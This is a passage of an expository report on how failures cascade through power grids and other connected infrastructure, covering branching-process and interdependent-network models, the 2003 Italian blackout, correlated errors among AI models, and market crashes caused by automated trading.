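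### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller failures gradually weaken society until something causes it to collapse. A faulty demand forecast could contribute only to the accumulative route.

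The accumulative argument has five premises:

1. Different AI systems cause disruptions that are minor or local at first.
2. Each disruption spreads to some connected systems, but not to all of them.
3. Disruptions from different sources interact, so together they do more harm than they would separately.
4. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself, and each new disruption is more likely to make matters worse.
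5. Once society is fragile enough, a modest shock sets off a cascade from which it cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has filled public debate with fakes, weakened digital security, extended surveillance and put many people out of work. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a global response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

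The scenario illustrates the fifth premise poorly because its trigger is so large. A blackout across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario does not show that a smaller shock would have been enough. The trigger is also an attack, and much of the earlier damage comes from deliberate manipulation and surveillance. An argument about accidents with narrow AI would need to explain separately what weakens society.

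The biggest problem is with the fourth premise, because societies also repair damage and learn from it. Suppose that each failure takes three points of resilience from a society. If the society regains only two before the next failure, its resilience will eventually run out, however strong it was at the start. If it regains all three, it can go on indefinitely, and if people learn enough to regain four, failures leave it stronger. The argument therefore holds only if damage outpaces repair for a long time.

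History gives some support to this objection. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance have all developed standards and institutions for managing their hazards. They conclude that improvement is possible, but that past success does not show whether a particular system's safeguards will be good enough.

Kasirzadeh does not answer the objection directly. Her diagram of the accumulative route zigzags to allow for local recoveries, but she assumes that fragility increases overall. She does discuss a related objection, that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but it is also an example of recovery, since most of those economies were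 growing again within a couple of years. She acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to recognise the point at which society can no longer contain the damage, and calls for simulations to investigate it.

A better reply is that the risk can be latent. People learn from failures they notice, but resilience can also decline while everything works. The operators in the invented accident lost their forecasting staff during years of good forecasts, when there was no failure to learn from. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, similarly argues that optimisation by AI could erode resilience and that communities could lose local knowledge they need in a crisis. Neither argument shows that the erosion is faster than repair, but both explain how it could continue unnoticed.

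Part of this may be testable on a small scale. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a proposal to test whether rules, monitoring, sanctions and repair mechanisms keep a group of AI agents from overusing shared resources such as memory, and help the group recover from failures. Such a test would be weak evidence about a whole country, but it could show which kinds of repair stop working under repeated stress.

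In Kasirzadeh's account, the faulty update could be an early disruption or the final shock, depending on the condition of society when it arrives. It might start a collapse in a fragile society, whereas a healthy one would have four days of disruption in three places and perhaps improve its testing as a result. Kasirzadeh recommends that oversight bodies in different sectors share data on emerging risks, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. Data from the 17 grids that coped would be important to share, because their near misses would otherwise attract little attention.

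### Which classification is most useful?

Each scheme directs attention to a different safeguard and leaves something out.

| Scheme | Safeguard it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grey and Segerie | Making the vendor responsible for testing updates | The route by which the failure spreads |
| Avin and colleagues | A way to schedule power stations without the model | The order in which systems fail |
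| Liu and colleagues | Sending updates to a few operators first | How a blackout grows once it has begun |
| Arnscheidt and colleagues | Keeping staff who can forecast by hand | The vendor's responsibility |
| Hacker and colleagues | A backup model trained on different data | The length of the blackout |
| Kasirzadeh | Sharing records of near misses between sectors | The point at which society becomes fragile |

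The safeguards are compatible, so an operator doesn't need to choose a single scheme. But recovery is probably the most informative basis for judging whether an accident could become a global catastrophe, since even a worldwide blackout would have to last a long time to kill 10 million people. If the three grids had stayed down for four months instead of four days because the collapse had damaged large transformers, the cause and spread of the software flaw would have been the same, but the death toll would probably have been far higher.

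Recovery depends partly on spread. If three grids lose power, they can borrow engineers and spare parts from the 57 that still have it, but if all 60 lose power, much less help is available. Recovery time is hard to predict, whereas the vendor can count how many operators will receive an update on the same night. Classifying by spread is therefore easier before an accident, even though the accident's severity may depend more on recovery.

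## How does one failure spread through connected networks?

The number of operators who receive a faulty update shows how far a flaw can spread, but it doesn't predict how many other systems will then fail. To predict this, engineers and physicists use mathematical models of cascades. The simplest models only count failures. Others track how a failed part's load shifts to its neighbours, or how two networks disable each other. Connecting systems more closely makes them safer in some models but not in others, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about what happens when a part fails.

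### Branching processes

A branching process treats a cascade like a family tree. The first failure is the parent, the failures it directly causes are its children, and their children form the next generation. The propagation rate, λ, is the average number of children per failure. If λ is 0.5, one initial failure causes half a failure on average in the first generation, a quarter in the next and so on. For any λ below 1, the average total is

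1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

A λ of 0.5 therefore gives 2 failures on average, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. Raising λ by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the average cascade ten times as large.

The average can be misleading because a few very large cascades account for most of it. The table below uses a Poisson distribution for the number of children, the usual choice when many parts each have a small chance of failing.

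| λ | Average total | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 2 |

An operator who watched a few dozen incidents might not notice any difference between 0.9 and 0.99, because the typical incident stops after one or two failures in both cases.

At λ = 1, each failure causes one more on average. The sum grows without limit, so the average cascade size is infinite, even though every cascade eventually ends. Large cascades also become much more likely. Below 1, their probability falls exponentially with size, whereas at exactly 1 a cascade ten times as large is only about 32 times less likely. Above 1, some cascades would never end in an infinite network. At λ = 1.5, 58% of them would go on forever. A real grid has a finite number of lines, so the cascade stops when too few are left to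 fail. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) adjusts the usual method of estimating λ to allow for this limit.

The best measurements of λ come from power lines, because utilities record when each one goes out of service. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) divides the number of child outages by the number of parent outages and gets 0.28, well below 1. Even at this rate, cascading raised the share of incidents with more than five lines out from 0.2% at the start to 2.7% by the end.

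The model also reproduces the sizes of real cascades fairly well. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, used nine years of records from a system of about 200 lines to predict the distribution of total outages from λ and the initial outages. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, also fitted a branching process to observed outages and judged the resulting distribution of total outages consistent with the records.

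However, these records do not directly show which outage caused which. Researchers usually infer this from timing, grouping outages into generations by the minute they start, as Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024) explain in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*. If a storm blows down one line and then another ten minutes later, the second outage can count as a child of the first even though the storm caused both. A measured λ may therefore include some common-cause failures.

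A single λ can also be too low if it covers only one network. Suppose each power grid failure causes 0.6 further failures in the grid and 0.3 in the telephone network, while each telephone failure causes 0.6 in its own network and 0.3 in the grid. An engineer who looks only at the grid would measure λ as 0.6 and expect 2.5 failures in total. Counting both networks, each failure causes 0.9 others, so the total is 10, of which almost six are in the grid. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies this idea to simulated blackouts on a standard 118-node test grid. It tracks line outages, lost load and isolated nodes together, and finds the system closer to the critical point than when it considers them separately.

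### Load redistribution

λ gives no reason why one failure should cause another. In a load-redistribution model there is one: a broken part's work passes to the parts that remain.

Suppose four parallel lines, A, B, C and D, carry 240 megawatts into a city. They are electrically identical, so they always share the flow equally, at 60 megawatts each. But B runs over tall trees and can carry only 75 megawatts before it sags too close to them. A and C can carry 100 each, and D can carry 130. Then a fault trips A.

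| Event | Lines left | Flow on each | Overloaded line | Demand to cut to stop the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trips | B, C, D | 80 MW | B | 15 MW |
| B trips | C, D | 120 MW | C | 40 MW |
| C trips | D | 240 MW | D | 110 MW |
| D trips | None | 0 | None | Too late |

The city loses all its power, although cutting about 6% of demand right after the first fault would have prevented this. A small difference in demand can also decide the outcome. At 225 megawatts, the loss of A puts exactly 75 megawatts on B, and the cascade never starts. At 226 megawatts, B is overloaded, and the whole city loses power if nobody intervenes.

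Motter and Lai (2002) generalized this idea in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. In their model, each pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, where α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. In the four-line example, B had an α of 0.25. When a node fails, the shortest paths change, and any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too.

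Motter and Lai found that large cascades occurred only when the load was spread very unevenly and one of the most heavily loaded nodes failed. A simulated network of 5,000 nodes with exactly three links each had no cascades even when α was only 0.05. Networks in which a few nodes carried much of the load usually survived a random breakdown, but removing one of the busiest nodes could affect more than 60% of such a network, even with α at 0.2. In their model of the western US grid, random breakdowns did not set off large cascades either, but the loss of a single very busy node did.

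This is somewhat reassuring about accidents, since a random fault will seldom hit one of the few busiest nodes. But not all accidents are random. A heavily loaded power line heats up and sags, so the lines whose loss would matter most may also be more likely to fail.

Electricity divides among all the available routes rather than following the shortest path, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles from the last one. OPA, a blackout simulator that Dobson, Carreras and others developed, models this with simplified power-flow equations. It removes a line, recalculates the flows, gives each overloaded line a chance of tripping and repeats the process until the cascade stops. Between simulated blackouts, it slowly raises demand and strengthens the lines that failed. Counting models can still summarize the results. Kim and Dobson (2010), in *Propagation of load shed in cascading line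 outages simulated by OPA*, fitted one such model, a branching process, to the simulator's blackouts to estimate how the loss of supply spreads.

### Networks that disable each other

The best-known model of interdependent networks comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010). It pairs each node in one network with a node in a second network of the same size. If one node in a pair fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it is cut off from the largest surviving cluster in its own network.

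A failure can spread back and forth between two networks. In an imaginary example, seven towns each have a power station and a telephone exchange that depend on each other. Power lines join the towns in the order 1–2–3–4–5–6–7, and telephone cables join them in the order 4–1–7–2–5–3–6.

1. Station 1 fails, and exchange 1 fails with it. The other six stations are still connected, but exchange 4 has lost its only cable.
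2. Exchange 4 is now useless, so station 4 shuts down. This splits the power network into 2–3 and 5–6–7. Only the larger group keeps working, so stations 2 and 3 fail.
3. Exchanges 2 and 3 fail with their stations. No cable now joins any two of the exchanges in towns 5, 6 and 7, and the system has fallen apart.

Without the telephone network, losing station 1 would have left six stations connected. The example exaggerates the danger because a chain breaks when it loses any middle link, while real networks have more alternative routes.

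Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model exactly for very large random networks. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, and m the fraction still working at the end. In a single network, a working node must have survived the initial failure and must be connected to the large cluster:

m = p(1 − e^(−km))

In a coupled pair, it must be connected to the large cluster in both networks, so the expression in brackets appears twice:

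m = p(1 − e^(−km))²

The pair has a working cluster only if p, the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure, is at least 2.4554/k, where k is the average number of links per node. Buldyrev and colleagues (2009), in a preprint of the same paper, put the critical average number of links for a single network at 1, which makes its threshold 1/k. If k is 4, the threshold is 0.614 for the pair and 0.25 for a single network, so a single network keeps a large cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes at random, but the pair collapses after losing just under 39%.

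The two equations give these results for k = 4:

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, one network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually, while the coupled pair drops from 37% to zero because of the square in the second equation. When m is small, halving it in a single network roughly halves the number of nodes that can stay connected, so a small cluster can survive. In a coupled pair, halving m cuts that number to about a quarter, so a cluster below a certain size keeps losing nodes until none are left. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also contrasts this abrupt collapse with the continuous decline of isolated networks.

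Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make random failures less dangerous in a single network because they hold it together. Coupling two networks reverses this effect, because a hub in one can depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node does.

### When more connections help

In that model, a link between the networks can only do harm. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies links that can also carry load away from overloaded nodes. It uses the sandpile model, in which grains of sand represent load and land on nodes at random. When a node has as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may cause its neighbours to topple.

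This model has a λ of exactly 1. A grain that lands on a node with three links has a one-in-three chance of toppling it, and a toppling node sends out three grains, so on average each moving grain sets one more in motion. The same is true for any number of links.

Brummitt and colleagues simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each and gave every node some probability of a link to the other network. As they raised this probability from almost zero to about 0.075, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by roughly 70%, because the second network absorbed excess load and returned little of it. Beyond 0.075 the chance rose again, because cascades crossed between the networks more easily and the additional links let the whole system hold more load.

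The number of links that is best for one network may be bad for the pair. The largest cascades across both networks grew as links were added, although the effect was fairly small and came mainly from the extra load. It largely disappeared when Brummitt and colleagues redirected existing links instead of adding new ones. The safest link probability may also differ between the two networks. When one had three internal links per node and the other four, it was about 0.05 for the smaller-capacity network and about 0.3 for the larger-capacity one.

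Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that their sandpile model does not follow the laws of electricity. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, therefore used a power-flow model of the 2,383-node Polish grid, paired with a communication network. They made 5% of the nodes fail at random and varied the fraction of grid nodes with a communication link. Once a minute, a simulated control centre collected data from the nodes it could reach and calculated the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloads.

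The effect of more coupling depended on what happened when a communication node failed. In the "Vulnerable" version, power stations and customers at that location immediately lost their connection to the grid, and more coupling made the grid less robust. In the "Intermediate" version, a power cut could disable a communication node, but losing the node only stopped the control centre from monitoring and controlling that location. In this version, more coupling made the grid more robust. It helped even more in the "Ideal" version, where communication nodes never failed.

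| Model | Effect of a failure on the other network | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev's model, as Korkali and colleagues ran it | The partner's connections fail | Less robust |
| Brummitt and colleagues | The other network receives extra load | Fewer large cascades in each network at first, then more |
| Korkali and colleagues, Vulnerable | A communication failure cuts off local supply and demand | Less robust |
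| Korkali and colleagues, Intermediate | A communication failure blocks monitoring and control | More robust |
| Korkali and colleagues, Ideal | Communications survive every power cut | More robust |

Korkali and colleagues consider the Vulnerable version unrealistic, because grid operators generally use private control networks with battery backup, and a power station does not stop as soon as it loses contact. This is a strong objection to applying Buldyrev's threshold to power grids. The engineer Seth Blumsack, quoted in Scienceline, also said that grids are much harder to bring down than they appear in models based only on network layout. Gerald Paul, one of Buldyrev's co-authors, defended such models as a way to measure a network's overall ability to withstand the loss of nodes.

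The benefit that Korkali and colleagues found comes from a model in which the control centre always calculates the best response to the data it has, and nodes within its reach always carry out its orders. A controller that made mistakes would help less and might do harm. More realistic physics can also make a grid look less safe. Without the communication network, the Polish grid was much more vulnerable in the power-flow model than in a simple model where failures spread between neighbours.

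### The 2003 blackout in Italy

Buldyrev and colleagues presented the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 as a real example of their mechanism. They wrote that power station shutdowns disabled parts of an internet network, which caused more stations to fail. The official investigation describes a different process.

According to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, the failures began in Switzerland at 03:01. A power line at about 86% of its capacity sagged too close to a tree and tripped. Operators could not reconnect it because the difference in electrical phase between its two ends was too large. Its load moved to other lines and pushed one of them, Sils–Soazza, to around 110% of its capacity. The operators did not know that Sils–Soazza could carry that load for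 only about 15 minutes.

At 03:11 the Swiss coordination centre phoned the Italian control room and asked it to reduce imports by 300 megawatts. The Italians had done so by 03:21, but the line was still overloaded. It tripped at 03:25, probably because it had also sagged towards a tree. The remaining lines into Italy disconnected within about 12 seconds.

Italy had been importing about a quarter of its power. Its automatic systems cut off some customers and briefly stopped the fall in frequency, but power stations kept disconnecting, and the grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. The last customers to get power back had been without it for over 18 hours.

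This closely fits the four-line example. A lost line overloaded its neighbours, and the operators' response was too small and too late. UCTE gives four main reasons for the blackout: the failed reconnection, the inadequate response to the overload, electrical instability in Italy, and the trees. None involves a communication network failure. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy disputed UCTE's interim account and said the Italian operator had reacted too slowly, but that dispute was also about people and grid loading.

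The source that Buldyrev and colleagues cite offers little more support for the claimed loop between power stations and the internet. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, De Porcellinis, Setola and colleagues, 2008) simulated how failures in the Italian grid would affect GARR, an internet backbone for research. In that model, communication nodes switch off when nearby parts of the grid lose too much power, which is half of the loop. For the other half, losing those nodes would have to shut down power stations, and a research network is unlikely to control them. For their own illustration, Buldyrev and colleagues linked each internet server to the nearest power station on the map.

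Korkali and colleagues cite reports that communication failures hindered the restoration of power in Italy, which would have prolonged the blackout without spreading it further. The blackout is therefore good evidence for load redistribution but weak evidence for interdependent collapse. This doesn't affect the mathematics of Buldyrev's model, but the model still needs a real example.

### Tests against recent outage records

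Modellers can't black out a country to test a model, so they rely on records of past failures, which are plentiful for small events. In a 2025 version of their paper, Dobson and colleagues examined 19 years of line outages from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in Washington and Oregon, and 12 years from New York's grid operator. They looked for connected groups of lines that went out within the same minute, mostly through automatic protection. In both regions, about 93% of these groups contained a single line.

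The New York data allow a simple test of the branching process. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, a λ of about 0.07 matches the share of groups with only one line. The process then predicts that about seven of the 7,362 recorded groups would have four or more lines, but 18 did. Although these counts are small, a constant λ seems to underestimate the number of larger events, as one would expect if each failure makes the next more likely.

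Dobson and colleagues instead fitted a distribution in which the probability of large groups of line outages falls more slowly than exponentially. In their fit, a group with twice as many lines is about 6% as likely. They then used the fit to generate artificial outage patterns and compared these with the real ones. This tests whether the model reproduces the data it was fitted to, which is easier than predicting a new kind of blackout.

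Most other recent work uses real data to choose where a simulated failure starts. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold and Webster, 2026) identifies groups of US counties with repeated power cuts and uses them as starting points for cascades through power and communication networks. *SPARC* (2026) simulates how European grid failures reach the internet. It matches each of its rules for choosing the first failures to documented events, such as the 2006 disturbance that split the continental grid into three and the 2025 Iberian blackout. Real data makes the starting points more believable but does not show that failures would spread as the simulations predict.

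Other models are based even less closely on real cascades. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) validates its method on a 39-node test grid. In *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026), simulated wind damage leads to 8.6 further line failures on average, about 5% of the lines that survived the wind. The simulation's overload thresholds are not the lines' actual ratings, so this figure is more useful for comparing lines than for predicting a storm's effects.

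Cascades are hard to model partly because data is lacking. *Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (2026) notes that detailed records of which components failed are generally not public. The public data often give only the total outages in each county, and different sets of broken lines can produce the same totals. A model could therefore match the public record of a storm but get the cascade wrong.

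The Iberian blackout shows a more basic limitation. It began with excessive voltage, which caused power stations to disconnect one after another, and models that track only overloaded lines would miss this. The simplified equations that Korkali and colleagues used hold every voltage at its normal level, so they cannot represent a voltage cascade. In a 2014 preprint, Korkali and colleagues also warn that these equations become particularly inaccurate for very large cascades, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

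*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) proposes a method that tracks voltage and the automatic protection of power stations. For one disturbance in a model of the British grid, the method predicted that 19 plants would trip. In a more detailed simulation, 17 tripped, including 16 of those predicted. For another disturbance, in a different test system, it predicted that 11 would trip, but only four did in the simulation. The method seems useful for finding dangerous events, though it can overestimate their size, and it was compared with another simulation rather than a real blackout.

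### Operators, repair and deliberate disconnection

Most of these models include no people. In Italy, people had 24 minutes to respond between the first and second line failures. Italy's pumped-storage plants, which use electricity to move water uphill for later use, were consuming about 3,500 megawatts that night, and UCTE concluded that shutting down the pumps would have been the right response. The Swiss centre, which had one operator on shift, asked for a reduction of less than a tenth of that amount. Chris Johnson, a computer scientist who analysed the accident, thought the causes arguably included too much reliance on computerised decision support.

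Such behaviour is difficult to turn into an equation. Korkali and colleagues made a rough attempt with a simulated control centre, but it acts every minute and always on a correct picture of the situation. A model with ideal operators would have predicted no blackout in Italy, while a model without operators would not account for the many incidents that they stop early. A λ measured from outage records already reflects some intervention by real operators, so it could change if a utility reduced its staff or gave them different tools.

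The models also mostly leave out repair. Motter and Lai remove failed nodes permanently, which is reasonable for a collapse that takes seconds, since nobody could fix anything in that time. But their model can therefore predict only how many nodes fail, not how long they stay out of service.

Some failures happen only if repair is slow. A telephone exchange with eight hours of battery power keeps working if grid power returns after six hours. If repairs take ten hours, the exchange fails after eight, which may delay the repair crews further. A model that simulates only 30 minutes, as Korkali and colleagues' does, would produce the same result in both cases.

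Deliberate disconnection can stop a cascade or contribute to one. Cutting off customers quickly would have saved the city with four lines. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) reports that Italy's automatic system could not cut off enough customers to balance supply and demand. Operators can also split a grid into separate islands. Buldyrev's model counts every node outside the largest cluster as failed, but an island can keep working if it has enough generation of its own. Italy became an island at 03:25 and its grid collapsed two and a half minutes later, while almost all of the grid on the other side of the Alps kept running.

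## What do AI systems change in a cascade?

None of the cascade models described so far includes an AI system. Adding one could increase or decrease the number of parts that fail at the start, the number of further failures each one causes, and the time people have to respond.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas worried mostly that AI could make cascades worse. In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), he applied Perrow's theory to AI and argued that even narrow AI often runs in tightly coupled, opaque networks, so its failures can cascade quickly and are hard to contain or even detect in time. He reasoned from how such systems are built, and there are still few accident records to test his argument against. In *SoK* (2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on AI and the security of critical infrastructure. Only 23 dealt with failures that spread from one system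 to another, and the reviewers call the evidence on such spread sparse. Their review also focuses on general-purpose AI and on attacks, so it mostly leaves out accidents with narrow AI. Much of the evidence on each mechanism therefore comes from related cases, such as language models, weather forecasts and conventional trading software.

### Shared errors

The usual worry about monoculture is that one unexpected event will defeat every system at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that reliance on one algorithm can do harm even without such an event. In their model, two firms hire from the same candidates, and each can use either its own recruiter or a shared ranking algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the next candidate on the same flawed ranking, rather than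 one chosen by independent judgment. Under some conditions, each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, but together they hire worse people than if both had used their recruiters. The result depends on competition for the same candidates, so it has little bearing on two waterworks with their own pumps. It may matter more where automated systems compete for something scarce, such as a neighbouring grid's spare electricity.

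AI systems can fail together without being identical. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. They divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio, while sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task.

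Reliability engineers use a simple formula, the beta-factor model, to estimate what such sharing costs. Suppose a control room has two backup systems. Each fails with probability p when the operators need it, and a share β of those failures have a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. If p is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000. Two independent backups would fail together once in a million times, so the shared causes make a double failure about 100 times as likely. Adding a third backup with the same weakness hardly reduces the risk.

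| Number of backups | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 | About 100,000 |

Improving each backup also helps less when backups can fail from a shared cause. If p falls to a tenth of its value, double failures become 100 times rarer for independent backups but only about ten times rarer if β stays at 0.1.

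Engineers normally estimate β from failure records, which are scarce for AI. Researchers have instead measured how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (13% if they chose at random) and 60% of the time on the second (33% at random). Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

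Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model based on the correlation within each pair predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, the gap suggests that all the models fail on some problems for a common reason.

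Choosing models from different families seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether 15 models judged statements to be true, reading the judgements from the models' internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false statements that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the judgements, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

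This may not hold for reliable equipment. If two systems each err with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use becomes

probability that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Two systems that are each wrong a quarter of the time, with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.26, are both wrong 11% of the time, less than twice the 6% expected if their errors were independent. If each is wrong only once in 1,000 times, the same ρ makes a joint error about 260 times as likely as it would be if their errors were independent. Even a ρ of 0.1 makes it about 100 times as likely, as in the beta-factor example. Using diverse systems could therefore help much more in a control room, where errors are rare, than on a test of hard questions, although a correlation measured on hard questions may not apply to rare failures.

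Weather and climate models are closer to the narrow AI that infrastructure depends on. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models of different designs from 30 starting dates. About 50% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all ten after one day, and about 60% after five days. If the errors were unrelated, the figure would be about 10%. Garg and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to the unpredictability of the weather, and all ten models also started from the same data.

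*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) compares AI climate models with models based on physical equations. Five physical models had average temperature errors ranging from 0.86°C too cold to 2.82°C too warm. Seven AI models had smaller errors on average. Five of the seven were slightly too warm in the training period, but under the new conditions of the test period, all seven were wrong in the same direction, too cold.

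Errors in the same direction add up. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) applies this to farming. If many farms follow advice with the same error, they all use too much fertiliser or all use too little, and the cost grows with the square of the total imbalance. Likewise, if 100 electric utilities each misjudge demand by 10 megawatts in random directions, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by about 100 megawatts. If all 100 guess too low, the shortfall is 1,000 megawatts.

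A shared model can still be the safer choice if it is good enough. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* against condemning monoculture through a quick analogy with agriculture. They accept that several algorithms provide more information than a single one of similar quality. This may not hold if the single algorithm is much better. For example, a shared model that fails one day in 10,000 is as reliable as two independent models that back each other up and each fail one day in 100.

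### Speed and feedback

Two well-known failures of high-speed automation happened on US financial markets, and both involved conventional algorithms rather than AI.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* called it an unsophisticated algorithm. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that US regulators published their findings that September.

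This simple rule allowed a feedback loop. High-speed traders bought contracts and sold them back and forth, which Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* calls a "hot-potato" effect. These trades raised the volume, and a program that sells 9% of the volume sells faster when volume rises. For example, if 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If traders pass contracts around until the volume doubles, it sells 18,000.

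The index fell about 3% in four minutes, as Gordon (2010) reported in *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*. The disturbance spread from futures to individual shares. The official report, excerpted on TraderPlanet, describes over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others as high as $100,000. Prices largely recovered that afternoon. The feedback loop is the official explanation, but several market participants disputed that the fund's sale caused the crash.

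The Knight Capital loss of 1 August 2012 involved much less feedback. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician at the brokerage forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function that could no longer recognise when it had filled an order. The function turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%.

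Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. No automatic control stopped the server once its orders went wrong. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

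These cases show that cascades can be dangerously fast without AI. AI might also make systems that share no code behave alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) put language-model agents into simulated financial markets and gave them misleading information. The market's tracking error, roughly how far prices strayed from their correct values, was five to seven times as large as with random noise alone, because the agents made the same mistakes together. Two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. It is not yet known whether this holds in real markets, where many traders use other methods.

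Thapa and colleagues warn that AI could also spread failures between infrastructures faster than people can respond. The added speed matters less during the final collapse of a power grid, which already takes only seconds or minutes, than during the slower decisions before it. In Italy in 2003, operators had 24 minutes between the first and second line failures. If linked AI systems scheduled power stations and rerouted electricity every few seconds, a mistake could pass through several of them before an operator finished reading the first alarm.

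### Errors that trip no alarm

Many alarms go off when a signal is missing or a value is outside its normal range. A forecasting program that crashes will trigger one, but a program that forecasts 900 megawatts for an evening when demand will reach 1,000 probably won't, because 900 is an ordinary value. Software that schedules power stations will then use the forecast as if it were correct.

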